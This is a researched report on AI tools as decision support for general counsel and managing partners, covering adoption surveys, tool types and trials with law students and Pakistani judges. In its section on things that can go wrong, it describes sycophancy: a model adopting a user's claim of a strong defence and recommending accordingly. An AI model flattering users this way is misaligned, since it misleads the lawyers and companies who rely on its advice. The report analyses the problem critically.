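# AI tools as decision support for general counsel and managing partners: uses, risks and oversight

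## What do senior lawyers decide, and where does an AI tool come in?

Decision support means using a tool to inform a choice that a person still makes. Two groups of senior lawyers now use artificial intelligence (AI) this way. A general counsel heads an organisation's legal department and advises its executives and board. A managing partner runs a law firm and is responsible for its business decisions and standards of work. Both trained in law, but they spend much of their week on questions that the law only partly settles, such as whether to pay off a claimant, when to tell customers about a stolen database, or whether to act for a client whom other firms have turned away.

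### The two jobs

Heineman (2016), a former general counsel of General Electric, wrote in *The Inside Counsel Revolution* that in large companies the general counsel has often replaced an outside firm's senior partner as chief adviser to the chief executive and the board. The job he describes covers law, ethics, risk and governance, and often tax or public affairs. Boards used to ask their lawyers about pending litigation, deal points and directors' duties. They now also expect help in building the value of the business, according to *GC Growth*, an article in ACC Docket, the magazine of the Association of Corporate Counsel.

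In a typical month, a general counsel might have to decide whether to fight or settle a lawsuit, and when to tell regulators and customers about an intruder in the company's network. The same month might bring an employee's claim that a manager is taking bribes, which may need a formal investigation, and a contract that the sales team wants to sign with an unlimited indemnity, a promise to cover whatever the other side loses. Some decisions involve almost no law. *The General Counsel Elevation Sensation* (2021), in the Harvard Law School magazine The Practice, reports Horacio Gutierrez, then chief legal officer of Spotify, as saying that no legislation anywhere told his company which online speech to allow.

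Some of the decisions senior lawyers work on belong to the client. Under the model rule reprinted in the American Bar Association's *Variations of the ABA Model Rules of Professional Conduct* (2021), a lawyer must abide by the client's decision whether to settle, and the Minnesota Legislature's *Minnesota Rules of Professional Conduct* contain the same sentence. A general counsel's client is the company. Many companies let their general counsel settle claims up to a set sum. Above that sum, the general counsel makes a recommendation and the chief executive or the board decides. An AI tool may therefore influence a recommendation that several other people adopt without seeing the tool's answer.

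A managing partner runs a business and has to keep its several hundred co-owners satisfied. LLRX's *Examining The Inner Workings of Law Firm Leadership* (2023) reports on a survey sent to about 250 firm leaders, most of them at the 200 highest-revenue American firms. Of those who answered, 56% did the job full time, 86% reported to an elected board or executive committee, and 59% had no formal job description. They wanted to spend their time on strategy but found that "thorny people issues" took up more of it. Their power is also limited because partners own the firm and clients often follow a partner who leaves, so a plan the partners dislike is unlikely to succeed. In The Practice's *Steering Law Firm Strategy* (2017), Laura Empson, a London professor who studies professional firms, describes a "leadership constellation" of practice heads, office heads and other influential figures around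 the person at the centre.

Managing partners handle decisions that no single partner can settle alone, such as whether to take a new client whose interests conflict with an existing client's, close a practice that is no longer profitable, or hire a lateral partner, meaning one who moves from a rival firm and may bring clients. According to the *2025 State of the Legal Industry Report* (2026) from SurePoint, which sells software to law firms, the 200 largest firms retain 76% of lateral partners for three years, so about one in four leaves within that time. Mergers are rarer and harder to undo. SurePoint counted 59 law firm combinations in 2025, its highest figure for any year.

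Law firms now face a question about pricing because AI shortens the work they bill by the hour. In *How AI is hollowing out the legal profession's judgment pipeline*, Runyon (2026) reports that Norah Olson Bluvshtein, chief legal operations officer at the firm Fredrikson & Byron, sees three possible futures. Firms could keep hourly billing and handle more volume, move towards fixed fees, or find that general AI models are good enough to replace expensive legal products. She expects some mixture of these.

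Both jobs also carry a duty to supervise. Under the comments to the professional rules that North Dakota Courts publish, lawyers who manage a firm or a company's law department must make reasonable efforts to set up policies for detecting conflicts of interest, tracking deadlines, accounting for client money and supervising inexperienced lawyers.

### Legal judgment and business judgment

Legal judgment is a view of what the law requires or permits and how a court or regulator is likely to respond. Business judgment is a choice among lawful options, based on money, reputation and appetite for risk. After a data breach, whether a statute requires the company to notify customers within a fixed number of days is a legal question. If the statute allows notice but does not require it, whether to tell customers is a business question, on which a lawyer's training gives no special authority.

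American professional rules draw the line in much the same place. Under the Nebraska Judicial Branch's *§ 3-501.13. Organization as client*, the lawyer's client is the organisation, and the lawyer ordinarily accepts its officers' decisions even when they seem imprudent. Decisions about policy and operations, including those that carry serious risk, are not the lawyer's to make. But a lawyer who knows that an officer is breaking the law in a way likely to harm the organisation substantially must act in the organisation's interest, which usually means referring the matter to a higher authority and, if necessary, to the board.

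The lawyer may still advise on the business side. The Nebraska Judicial Branch's *§ 3-502.1. Advisor* requires independent professional judgment and candid advice, and allows that advice to draw on moral, economic, social and political considerations. Olga Mack, a legal technology executive whom Runyon interviewed for Thomson Reuters (a seller of legal AI), uses "business judgment" for the related skill of turning sound legal reasoning into priorities and trade-offs that a client can act on. A legally correct memo may not help a chief executive decide what to do.

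Heineman says a general counsel should ask first "Is it legal?" and then "Is it right?", and must never weigh the costs and benefits of obeying the law. On his view, unlawful options have to be ruled out before anyone compares the costs of the rest. That order matters when an AI tool helps with the comparison, because a chatbot asked for the cheapest course can treat a fine as one more cost, just as a spreadsheet can.

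### The parts of a decision

Decision analysis is a method for making choices under uncertainty that drug and oil companies have used for decades. *Making Legal Decisions and Managing Legal Risks in an AI World* (Celona, Heggemann and Seiver, 2025) applies it to law and divides the inputs to a decision into three groups: the alternatives, the information (with its probabilities), and the decision-maker's preferences about risk and about money now versus later. For legal work, it helps to divide the information into facts and law, and to ask separately who bears the loss.

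Suppose a distributor sues a manufacturer for ending its contract early and then offers to settle. Besides accepting or refusing, the manufacturer could make a counter-offer, propose mediation, ask the court to throw out part of the claim, or offer a new contract in place of cash. A chatbot will list these options in seconds and may include one that the lawyers had missed, but it has no access to facts such as the distributor's founder's willingness to accept an apology and half the money. Some of the facts are in documents, which AI tools summarise quickly, and others are in the memories of people whom nobody has interviewed. A tool can also find the leading cases on termination clauses and explain them.

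AI tools help less with probabilities, although they can always produce a percentage. Celona and colleagues accept that AI can give average odds for a body of past cases, but deny that it can place the present case within that body or, more usefully, identify what the lawyer could do to shift the odds. That denial is too sweeping for a chatbot that has processed the whole file, since it will at least offer reasons why the case differs from the average. The quality of those reasons has to be judged from evidence.

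The client has to supply the values. The manufacturer may care more about deterring its forty other distributors than about the cost of this dispute, or it may need the dispute resolved before a bank renews a loan. A tool can prompt for such aims and apply them consistently once someone has stated them. The tool also bears none of the loss, which falls on the company and its shareholders, perhaps on an insurer, and in a law firm on the partners' own income. The adviser can lose too. Heineman lists fear of the chief executive's retribution and worry about pay among the reasons in-house lawyers don't speak up.

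### Why a citation is easier to check than a settlement

Lawyers can check a citation within minutes by looking up whether the case exists and contains the quoted passage. They can check much drafting in a similar way, by comparing a proposed clause with the company's standard terms. Omissions are harder to check, since finding a case the tool missed may mean doing the research again, but there is still a right answer to find.

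A decision to settle can't be checked against a known right answer. If the manufacturer pays $2 million, nobody will learn what the court would have awarded. If it goes to trial and loses $5 million, refusing the offer may still have been sound given what the company knew at the time, because a claim with a one-in-five chance of success sometimes succeeds. Likewise, hiring the lateral partner who leaves in the third year may have been a sound decision. The results of such decisions come late and one at a time, and each depends partly on luck.

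This makes it hard to learn from experience whether a tool gives good advice. Celona and colleagues argue that AI predicts well when the data are good, the system that produces them is stable, and the user is predicting many outcomes; it also helps to have many chances to tune the method, as in online advertising. A general counsel who decides on six large settlements a year has few of those advantages.

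Some lawyers draw a clear line between work for AI and work for people. Runyon reports that Kevin Lee, who directs an institute on AI and democratic governance, distinguishes "syntactic" work, such as reviewing contracts and compiling research, at which AI excels, from "semantic" work, which requires independent judgment and loyalty to a client. An in-house lawyer quoted in Taft's *AI and Human Judgment in the General Counsel's Office*, a law firm's bulletin, likewise leaves prioritising, counselling and risk assessment to the general counsel. This is a sensible view of who should own the decision, but it does not fully describe how people use the tools, because a chatbot will answer "Should we settle?" as readily and confidently as it will summarise a contract.

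### Four kinds of tool

General chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT run on large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on text to answer questions and draft documents in ordinary language. The model builds its answer by calculating which words are likely to come next. Lawyers can use it to discuss any part of a decision, from the wording of a clause to the mood of a board. But it can also hallucinate, which means presenting a false statement or an invented source as fact. Confidentiality is another risk, because privilege, the legal protection that keeps communications between lawyer and client out of evidence, may not cover what a lawyer types into a chatbot.

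Many legal AI assistants use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the model first fetches documents, such as cases or contracts, and then bases its answer on them. Lawyers can read the sources, which makes an invented case easier to catch, though the model may still misread a real one. Celona and colleagues surveyed these products in 2025, relying largely on the vendors' own websites. Harvey offered research with cited answers, contract analysis and document review, and Legora offered much the same. The researchers found no clear information on whether either product aims to predict how a case will end. Blue J, a Canadian product for tax and employment law, was earlier advertised as giving outcome probabilities for tax cases, but by 2025 it was marketed as a research and drafting tool.

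Outcome-prediction systems work from court records. Pre/Dicta, an American product, uses data on individual judges and hundreds of other variables to forecast rulings, such as whether a judge will dismiss a claim at an early stage. Predictice and Case Law Analytics do comparable work for French courts. Lex Machina and Westlaw's litigation analytics mostly show what happened in similar past cases and leave the lawyer to infer what will happen in the current one. The test of a forecasting system is its calibration, or how closely its stated probabilities match results. Events given a 70% chance should happen about 70% of the time, which can only be checked over many lawsuits.

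Celona and colleagues are sceptical of these systems because nearly all disputes settle on terms that stay secret. In a promotional video for Lex Machina, they noticed that three of the 149 cases relevant to the example had gone to trial. Two of the three authors have a commercial interest in decision analysis, the alternative to these systems. Celona is a decision-analysis consultant, and Heggemann works for Eperoto, which sells decision-tree software. Their point about tiny samples is still valid, but it applies less to forecasts of early rulings, because judges make those rulings often and in public.

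Decision-tree software, the fourth kind, need not contain any AI. The user draws a branch for each possible outcome of an uncertain event (the court admits the expert's report, or excludes it) and enters probabilities and sums of money. The program then calculates the average result of each course of action, which the user can compare with a settlement offer. Eperoto, SettleIndex and Mitigaze make versions for lawyers. The arithmetic is reliable, but the user supplies the inputs, so if the probabilities are too optimistic, the result will be too. Few lawyers know the method, according to Celona and colleagues, because law schools do not teach it. AI is involved when someone asks a chatbot to propose the branches or estimate the probabilities, and the result may then look precise but be based on numbers that nobody has examined.

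### Words for what can go wrong

Several kinds of error can arise between the question and the decision, and some begin with the wording. A framing effect is a change in judgment caused by how someone describes the same facts, for example as a gain or as a loss. The manufacturer's $2 million payment looks like a $3 million saving compared with a $5 million claim, but like a $2 million loss compared with a win at trial. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user's stated view or adopt the user's account of the facts. If a general counsel types "we have a strong defence, should we reject this offer?", the model may accept that the defence is strong and recommend rejecting the offer.

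Other errors come from the reader. Anchoring occurs when the first number or draft a person sees influences their later judgment. If a chatbot first suggests $2 million, the lawyer's own estimate may move towards that figure even after the lawyer has dismissed the reasoning behind it. Overreliance means accepting AI output that the user should have rejected or checked. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's wrong advice or to miss what the machine failed to flag. For example, a lawyer whose review tool marks six risky clauses in a contract may never read a seventh that the tool missed.

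## How do general counsel and managing partners use AI on decisions today?

Estimates of the share of legal departments using generative AI ranged from 36% to 87% in 2026. The lower figure, from the Association of Corporate Counsel (ACC, 2026), is the share already in "active deployment". The higher one comes from FTI Consulting's *AI Adoption in Corporate Legal Departments Doubles* (2026), a press release on its annual report with the software company Relativity. Estimates from the Thomson Reuters Institute's *2026 State of the Corporate Law Department Report* (2026), KPMG (2026) and a poll by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, covered in Bloomberg Government's *Most In-House Litigation Teams Using Advanced AI, Despite Risks* (2026), fall in between.

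| Survey | Who answered, and when | Result | What the sponsors sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACC | 1,049 chief legal officers in 43 countries; published January 2026 | 36% of departments in active deployment | ACC represents in-house lawyers; its partner FTI sells legal technology services |
| Thomson Reuters Institute | Corporate general counsel; published March 2026 | Almost half have a company-wide tool | Legal research and legal AI |
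| Bloomberg Government | Over 400 US general counsel and litigation staff; September 2025 | 64% use customised generative tools | Norton Rose Fulbright sells legal services |
| KPMG | 468 general counsel and senior legal leaders; November 2025 to February 2026 | 72% have mostly or fully implemented AI tools | Legal services, some of them built on AI |
| FTI Consulting | 30 interviews in September 2025, and a separate survey of 224 that summer | 87% report use within their teams | Relativity sells legal AI |

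Much of the variation in reported AI use comes from surveys asking different questions. If two lawyers in a department of fifty use a chatbot to summarise emails, the general counsel can truthfully report AI use within the team, though few people would call that active deployment.

The 87% may also come from very few people. FTI does not say which of its two groups the figure describes, but 26 of the 30 interviewees would be 87%. The previous edition, Relativity's *The General Counsel Report 2025* (2025), drew on 34 general counsel and chief legal officers, and 15 of them would be the 44% that FTI gives for 2025. If the percentages do describe these groups, the "doubling" compares 15 people in one year with 26 in the next. Thomson Reuters drew on far more interviews, over 2,300 according to *Thomson Reuters report spotlights gap in legal teams' value* (Tarre, 2026).

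Companies that sell AI to lawyers publish the highest figures for its use. Robbie (2026) reports that 87% of in-house leaders told Legora, the legal AI company, that AI was essential to their daily work. Axiom (2026), which supplies lawyers to companies and so has a commercial reason to find low AI use, surveyed 528 in-house leaders in March and found that only 7% of teams had scaled their use of AI. ACC's 36% is probably the best single estimate of how many departments routinely used AI by the start of the year. Most respondents to these surveys answered between mid-2025 and March 2026, so they were describing older models than lawyers can use now.

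Law360 Pulse's *The 2026 AI Survey* (2026) found that 70% of lawyers in law firms use AI at least once a week. A survey by 8am, a software company that sells to law firms, found that 28% of legal professionals use generative AI every day and another 31% several times a week, according to NBI's *8am's 2026 Legal Industry Report Looks at The Legal Profession's AI Moment*. Firms have moved more slowly than the people who work in them, and only 9% in the same survey had a written AI policy that they actively enforced, according to LawNext's *AI Adoption Among Legal Professionals Has More Than Doubled in a Year* (2026).

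Many of these lawyers use general chatbots. Bad Faith's *AI ROI More Than a Feeling*, a newsletter article on another Thomson Reuters report, puts the use of public tools such as ChatGPT at 60% in corporate legal teams and 55% in law firms. It puts the use of products made for lawyers at only 35% in law firms.

### Pressure from the board

Some of the pressure to adopt AI comes from chief executives and boards. In ACC's survey, 47% of chief legal officers said their chief executive expected them to become proficient in technology and AI, while 35% named budget and resource limits as their main barrier to success. At the association's 2026 annual meeting, Shannon Klinger, who leads Moderna's lawyers, said consultants were telling chief executives and boards that law was the last professional service AI had not disrupted. The consultants claim that AI can cut the legal budget by 30%. Legal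 500's *Crossing the AI Chasm* (2026), an article by the moderator of Klinger's panel, adds that few general counsel would accept that number, but a board might if the legal team had no figure of its own.

Executives also want their lawyers to do more than state the law. A general counsel in retail told the Thomson Reuters Institute that when a subject is risky, the company never wants just the legal opinion and also asks the lawyer how to decide. Only 17% of the executives surveyed called their legal department a significant contributor to the business, compared with 86% of general counsel. This gives lawyers a motive to try a tool that will turn a legal memo into a business recommendation in a minute or two.

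### Tasks and decisions

Legal departments report using AI mostly for work on documents. In FTI's figures, 83% were using or experimenting with generative AI to summarise, 63% to identify contract clauses, 53% to transcribe recordings and 37% for a first review of documents. KPMG's categories are closer to decision-making. Of its respondents, 64% said they had mostly or fully implemented AI in board and executive reporting, 64% in strategic planning and innovation, and 63% in risk management and litigation support.

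These categories are too broad to show much about how legal departments use AI on decisions. A department that uses AI to shorten board papers would give the same answer as one that uses it to work out whether the board should settle a dispute. All ten activities on KPMG's list scored between 61% and 70%, which may mean that respondents were rating their use of AI in general rather than each activity.

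In October 2025, Paragon Legal, which supplies lawyers to corporate legal departments, asked 500 legal professionals and business leaders about using AI in decisions. *Human oversight remains key in legal profession's adoption of artificial intelligence* (So, 2026) reports that 37% would entrust AI with influencing significant legal decisions, 53% would trust it only under human supervision, and 47% would bar it from affecting courtroom strategy. According to ABA Journal's *How much do legal leaders trust artificial intelligence in high-stakes decisions?*, 65% thought AI should be used for legal support rather than for attorney-led decisions.

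These people's actions were less cautious than their views. According to So, 31% of them had changed a legal opinion at AI's suggestion, and 36% were applying AI-generated insights that nobody had fully validated. Changing an opinion is sometimes right, as when a lawyer learns of a missed filing deadline. But legal opinions directly inform choices about settling or disclosing, so a rule that AI may support decisions without influencing them would be hard to follow.

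Paragon's sample mixes business leaders with lawyers, so the 37% does not describe general counsel alone. Paragon also earns its money from human lawyers, which gives it a reason to publicise doubts about AI. By contrast, in a survey by Ironclad, which sells contract software, 99% of general counsel and other legal leaders said they trusted the technology, according to The Akron Legal News. Both results could be accurate, because a general counsel may well trust a tool to extract renewal dates from contracts but refuse to use it when deciding whether to sue.

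Paragon also surveyed more than 250 legal professionals in the autumn of 2025 about which tasks they would not use AI for. ABA Journal's *Nearly half of in-house legal professionals report internal conflict because of AI* reports that 45% ruled out AI for the final approval of contracts and 42% for judgments on ethics and compliance. Neither group was a majority, yet only one in five respondents placed high trust in AI-generated legal work, and two-thirds had needed to override or correct it.

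### What senior lawyers describe doing

The simplest way to use AI on a decision is as a sounding board. FTI Technology's *The Seventh Annual General Counsel Report* (2026) quotes an unnamed general counsel whose company has an internal chatbot and whose team will "engage with it before taking any action". Another says that generative AI often gives incorrect information and never the full answer, and would use it only "as an initial view". The second lawyer sounds much warier, but both consult the tool at the start, when they may not yet have a view and are most likely to anchor on its answer. The habit seems common among lawyers generally. In 8am's survey, 54% of those who used general-purpose AI tools used them for brainstorming.

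Klinger is one of the few lawyers to have given an account under their own name. About three years ago she held a two-hour session for Moderna's legal leadership in which each person brought a real problem and worked through it with a generative AI tool. The Legal 500 article reports that most left with the start of a solution, but it does not describe the problems or what became of the solutions.

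Moderna's lawyers also use AI to compare the terms of the company's standard licensing agreements with deals that its peers have filed publicly, which helps them prepare for negotiations. If the other side claims that nobody in the industry accepts a particular cap on liability, a team with that comparison can check. The comparison is easy to verify because the filed agreements are public.

Other departments use AI to notice risks that people might overlook. Moderna uses it to monitor compliance processes, such as its dealings with healthcare professionals. Hossein Nowbar of ServiceNow described AI agents (programs that carry out a series of steps with little supervision) that link human resources and legal systems that had never exchanged data. The human resources department pays for the project because it benefits directly. In Paragon's autumn survey, about a quarter of respondents had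 fully automated some flagging of risks. A flag can prompt a decision, such as whether to open an investigation, but somebody still has to make it. Elastic's legal team, led by Carolyn Herzog, began with a narrower tool, an internal chatbot that answers routine questions about company policies and non-disclosure agreements.

A lawyer can also ask a chatbot to argue the other side. In the earlier example, the manufacturer's general counsel might give it the termination letter and the contract and ask for the distributor's strongest arguments, then for the questions a sceptical director would raise about the settlement. This takes little effort and could help a lawyer who has spent months building one side of a case. Neither KPMG's ten activities nor the tasks in FTI's press release include this use, so their figures don't measure how many lawyers do it.

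All these accounts come from people speaking at a conference or to a survey's sponsor, where successes are easier to talk about than failures. None describes a particular settlement or investigation from the lawyer's prompt through to the result.

### Decisions about running a law firm

There is less evidence on managing partners. Law360 Pulse's 70% covers lawyers at firms in general, so an associate who drafts a brief with AI counts the same as a managing partner who uses it to test a merger plan. A managing partner considering a lateral hire could ask a general chatbot to challenge the candidate's forecast of which clients will follow, or to list the objections other partners are likely to raise. Products built on case law have little to offer on such questions. The survey figures do not show how often managing partners use chatbots this way.

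Much more is known about the decisions that managing partners have had to make because of AI, and clients prompted many of them. KPMG found that 82% of general counsel expect law firms to document and explain how they use AI, and that 87% think fees based on value or outcome suit them better than fees based on time. *64% of In-House Counsel Expect GenAI to Reduce Reliance on Outside Counsel* reports a 2025 survey that the litigation software company Everlaw ran with the ACC, in which half of respondents also expected to pay less for outside lawyers.

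At the ACC meeting, however, a law firm panellist said that most of the client guidelines the firm receives on AI prohibit or heavily restrict using it, and that clients have rarely revisited them since the early stories about hallucinations. The Legal 500 article cites a survey by its author's own company, in which 92% of legal leaders expected lower rates when firms use AI, though most were not getting them. A managing partner may therefore have to pay for AI licences, and perhaps promise a discount, before knowing which clients will allow the firm to use AI.

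Firms also have to choose whom to train first. In 8am's survey, 39% named paralegals as a priority, 30% partners and 26% associates. According to LawNext, 8am was surprised that partners ranked above associates, because AI is best at the routine work that partners do least. 8am suggested that partners' influence over firm decisions might explain the ranking, which would fit a business where the managing partner depends on the other partners' consent.

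### Did the decisions get better?

Lawyers who use AI mostly say it helps. ACC surveyed 284 chief legal officers, general counsel and legal operations staff and found that 81% thought generative AI sped up legal work. Three-quarters of KPMG's respondents said it had delivered measurable value, but only 26% strongly agreed that their department had defined and tracked measures of success. Axiom found that 83% could not measure whether their AI spending was working.

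A workshop at Harvard Law School in June 2026 produced similar results. The Practice's *Moving from Adoption to Responsible Impact* (2026) reports that 60 general counsel and senior legal operations leaders attended the event, which the software company Workday sponsored. Fewer than 5% of departments measured AI with systematic data on outputs such as quality and cost, and half did not track errors. People who attend a workshop on measuring AI probably measure more than their peers, so the typical department may measure even less.

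The participants also worked on an invented case about a drug company that had used AI for 18 months. Its contracts closed 40% faster, over 90% of its lawyers had adopted the tools, and it was buying 18% fewer hours from outside firms. Its general counsel still could not prove to the board that the tools worked. All three figures could improve while the department made worse decisions, for example by settling quickly for too much money.

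The moderator of the ACC panel recommends running AI projects as small trials, in which the team first writes down what it expects and measures its current performance. This is straightforward for contract turnaround, because a department can time a few hundred contracts before and after. Settlements are much harder to test because they are few and differ from one another. Finding out whether a chatbot led to better terms would require comparing lawyers who used it with similar lawyers who decided the same dispute without it, and none of these surveys made that comparison.

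## Does AI improve the legal work on which decisions rest?

Before a company decides whether to settle, a lawyer has usually worked out the relevant law, applied it to the facts and revised the analysis for whoever approves the payment. Several research teams have tested AI on this kind of work in randomised controlled trials, which assign people to conditions by chance so that other factors are unlikely to explain a difference in results. Most of these trials tested law students, and one tested trial judges in Pakistan.

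### The Minnesota trial

Many lawyers worry that if AI digests the law for them, they won't understand it when they need to use it. Four University of Minnesota professors, Nicholas Bednar, David Cleveland, Allan Erbsen and Daniel Schwarcz, tested this in a trial with about 100 second- and third-year law students. They published it in April 2026 as *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning*, and the blog post *To AI or not to AI* (2026) reprints the abstract. Schwarcz said in the American Arbitration Association podcast episode *Can AI Make Lawyers Better* that the trial ran in autumn 2025 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, then among the most capable models. Google had released two newer versions by the time the paper appeared, according to *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning*, a Midwest Frontier AI article by a consultant who had commented on a draft.

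Each student played a law firm associate writing a memo for a partner. The topic was servitudes over personal property, which are restrictions on the use of goods that also bind later owners. The memo could draw only on five supplied sources. Half the students worked without AI. The other half used Gemini and were told to upload the sources and ask for a synthesis, then read the sources themselves, check the output and ask follow-up questions.

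Three more tasks followed. The time limits below come from Midwest Frontier AI, and the scores come from GIPA's *The evidence underneath* (2026), an unsigned research summary.

| Task | Time allowed | Who used Gemini | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise the rule from five sources | 75 minutes | Half the students | Memos scored about 60% higher with AI |
| Answer six multiple-choice questions without the sources | 10 minutes | Nobody | The two groups averaged 3.86 and 3.88 correct answers |
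| Apply the rule to a client's facts | 60 minutes | Nobody | Students who had used AI earlier did about 24% better |
| Revise the second memo | 20 minutes | Everyone | Weak memos improved and strong ones got worse |

On the first memo, the average student without AI ranked at the 25th percentile for quality and the average student with AI at the 71st, according to an account of the trial by the Indian law firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas. The students with AI also finished sooner.

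After losing access to Gemini, these students wrote better memos on the client's problem than students who had not used it, although the professors had preregistered a prediction that they would do worse. Schwarcz suggests that AI helped them understand the rule and that they carried this understanding into the next task. The advantage disappeared when the researchers controlled for the quality of the first memo, which fits his explanation.

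It also fits a simpler explanation. Students could consult their first memo while writing the second, and those who had used AI had better notes. The two groups did equally well on the multiple-choice test, which they took without notes. With only six questions, the test might have missed a small difference in understanding, but on this evidence the notes probably helped more than what students remembered.

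A general counsel can consult the AI-assisted memo while writing a settlement recommendation. Answering a director's questions in the boardroom is closer to the closed-book test, where earlier use of AI made no difference.

The results of the revision task should worry good writers. GIPA reports that the lowest-scoring student gained 1.91 points and the highest-scoring lost 8.08. Schwarcz's explanation, which he calls speculation, is that students with 20 minutes left in a three-hour session accepted edits that blurred wording they had chosen with care. Chance may also have played a part, because a memo that gets an unusually high mark once will tend to get a lower one the next time. The trial cannot show how much of the drop AI caused, because all the students used AI to revise and there were no unaided revisions for comparison.

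Other research, however, suggests that people do worse after they stop using AI. In Bloomberg Law's *University of Texas Law Alters AI Policy to Stop Skills Loss* (2026), Julian Nyarko, a Stanford law professor, called the evidence "complicated". He cited a Cornell study in which students who used AI on one task did worse on later tasks and gave up sooner. The Minnesota students were told to read the sources and check the output, which may have protected them from this effect. Schwarcz says that a different study design could have produced the result he expected. He still bans AI for his first-year students because nobody has measured how years of using it affect a lawyer's skills.

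### From GPT-4 to reasoning models

Earlier trials found smaller gains. In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz gave law students realistic legal tasks with or without GPT-4, the OpenAI model released in 2023. Students with GPT-4 worked much faster, but the quality of their analysis rose only slightly and not on every task. In *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis*, Choi and Schwarcz (2023) used law school exams and found that GPT-4 helped with simple multiple-choice questions but not with complex essays. Students at the bottom of the class did better with it, while those at the top did worse.

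*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) tested whether two better tools would help more. One was o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before it answers. The other was Vincent AI, vLex's legal research tool, which uses RAG. The journal version is dated 2026, but the team first released the results in March 2025, and both products are old by current standards.

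The trial had 127 students from Minnesota and Michigan (Michigan Law Quadrangle, 2025). Each completed six tasks, two with o1-preview, two with Vincent and two without AI. The tasks included an email to a client, a legal memo, an analysis of a complaint and a contract. The researchers chose them as typical work for a junior associate, according to the trial's registration, *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks* (Barry, 2024).

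AI improved quality on four of the six tasks, but not on the contract task. Most of the improvement was in clarity and organisation, according to LawNext's *Another new study of legal AI shows some models can significantly improve* (2025), although o1-preview also deepened the legal analysis on three tasks. Best of AI, a news aggregator, reports that o1-preview raised quality by 10% to 28% and productivity by 34% to 140%, and that Vincent raised productivity by 38% to 115%.

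A rise from at most 28% to about 60% in the Minnesota trial suggests that newer models help more, but the tasks also differed, and summarising five supplied documents suits an LLM unusually well. The effect on strong students has also varied between trials. Schwarcz says that o1-preview and Vincent helped everyone, including the high performers whom GPT-4 had held back. If so, the harm in the Minnesota revisions may have come more from the task or from tiredness than from the model.

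Simpler AI tools can also save time. *Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024) found that law students worked 30% faster, with no loss of quality, when AI highlighted the relevant passages in a document. AI summaries of the same material made no difference. Highlighting may have worked because it sends the reader to the original words.

Participants in the six-task trial were poor judges of how much AI had helped them. GIPA reports that they rated it about equally helpful on every task, although it had not improved the quality of their non-disclosure agreements. They also underrated o1-preview on the tasks where it helped most. Surveys in which general counsel say AI has improved their department's work have the same weakness.

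### Judges in Pakistan

Unlike students in an experiment, Pakistan's trial judges have a large backlog, and the country has fewer than two judges for every 100,000 people. For *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) worked with the judiciary to build JudgeGPT, a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4 family of models, which newer models have since surpassed. For each question, it searches about 129,000 Pakistani judgments and statutes, passes the ten best-matching extracts to the model, and cites them in footnotes that the judge can open.

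The researchers enrolled 1,559 judges, about half of the country's trial judiciary, and divided them by chance into three groups:

- 1,197 judges received JudgeGPT and targeted training in how to use it. They attended six evening lectures over three weeks and practised research, summarising, drafting and checking citations.
- 180 received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law.
- 182 took the general course without getting JudgeGPT.

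The groups are so unequal because the judicial academy wanted more judges to have the targeted training.

Judges without that training made little use of the tool. Over 40 weeks, judges with targeted training logged in nearly 60 times each and sent more than 200 prompts, while those with the general course logged in about 20 times and sent fewer than 50 prompts. A managing partner who buys licences for the whole firm and sends round a link will probably see usage close to the lower figures.

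Districts with the median level of exposure, where about a fifth of the judges had received the tool and the targeted training, also resolved 6.3% more cases than they would have with no trained judges. That is 1,848 extra cases a year in a district that typically resolves about 29,200. Judges did not report working longer hours.

The researchers got this figure by comparing districts with many early-trained judges to districts with few, before and after the training. They did this instead of comparing the three groups because Pakistan publishes its court records by district, not by judge, and the latest available were for 2024. The result held up when they left out one region at a time and when they reshuffled the assignments 1,000 times to see how often chance would produce it. Still, it rests on a single year of records after the training began.

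The size of the effect is also hard to explain. If a fifth of the judges produced all of a 6.3% increase, they must have resolved roughly 30% more cases each. A chatbot they opened about three times every two weeks seems unlikely to account for that much. Perhaps the course taught habits that saved time without the tool, or trained judges helped their colleagues. The true effect may also be smaller.

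Faster decisions might be worse, so Mehmood and colleagues looked at appeals. A comparable rise in exposure was associated with about 0.15 fewer appeals per 1,000 resolved cases, a change of less than 1%. The fall is not statistically significant after the strictest corrections, so the safest reading is that the appeal rate did not change. The researchers could not yet examine how often higher courts reversed the decisions, because those appeals take years.

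An appeal can also miss a serious error. Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas describes an Indian insolvency ruling that relied on six authorities, three of which did not exist. The bank's counsel had never cited them; they came from the tribunal's own research. The ruling survived its first appeal before the Supreme Court dealt with the matter in July 2026.

The team also had a GPT model pick the better of two judgments by the same judge, one written before the training and one after. The model picked the later judgment in 59% of pairs from judges with targeted training and 42% of pairs from the group without JudgeGPT. Two Pakistani lawyers who checked a sample agreed with the model's choices about 71% of the time and with each other 73% of the time. An AI grader may be biased towards prose that AI has helped to write, but its agreement with the lawyers makes the result more credible.

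In the chat logs, judges used nearly 60% of their prompts to seek information, such as an explanation of a procedure or a legal concept. In about a fifth, the judge had already reached a conclusion and wanted help writing it up. In another fifth, the judge asked JudgeGPT to assess the right outcome, supply the reasoning, or write an order with little input.

Compared with the general course, targeted training led judges to use the tool more for improving and summarising text and less for open questions not tied to a particular statute or precedent. The targeted course had warned them that models are especially prone to hallucinate on such questions. A legal department could similarly give the tool a contract and ask whether a particular clause allows termination for late payment, rather than ask whether the company can end the relationship.

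Even with an official tool, JudgeGPT, sitting judges handed over a substantial part of the decision about one time in five. Mehmood and colleagues conclude that the judges did not treat it as an autonomous decision-maker, which is a fair description of most prompts. Senior lawyers using a private chatbot, with nobody reading the logs, may well also hand over substantial parts of their decisions.

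### Accuracy, and how AI answers compare with experts'

A better-organised memo can still contain false statements. Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance* reports that graders in the trial of o1-preview and Vincent found 11 invented facts in work done with o1-preview, 3 in work done with Vincent and 4 in work done without AI. If every student finished, each condition produced 254 pieces of work, so such errors were rare. The difference between Vincent and no AI is too small to be meaningful. One would expect a higher count from o1-preview because it answers without looking up sources.

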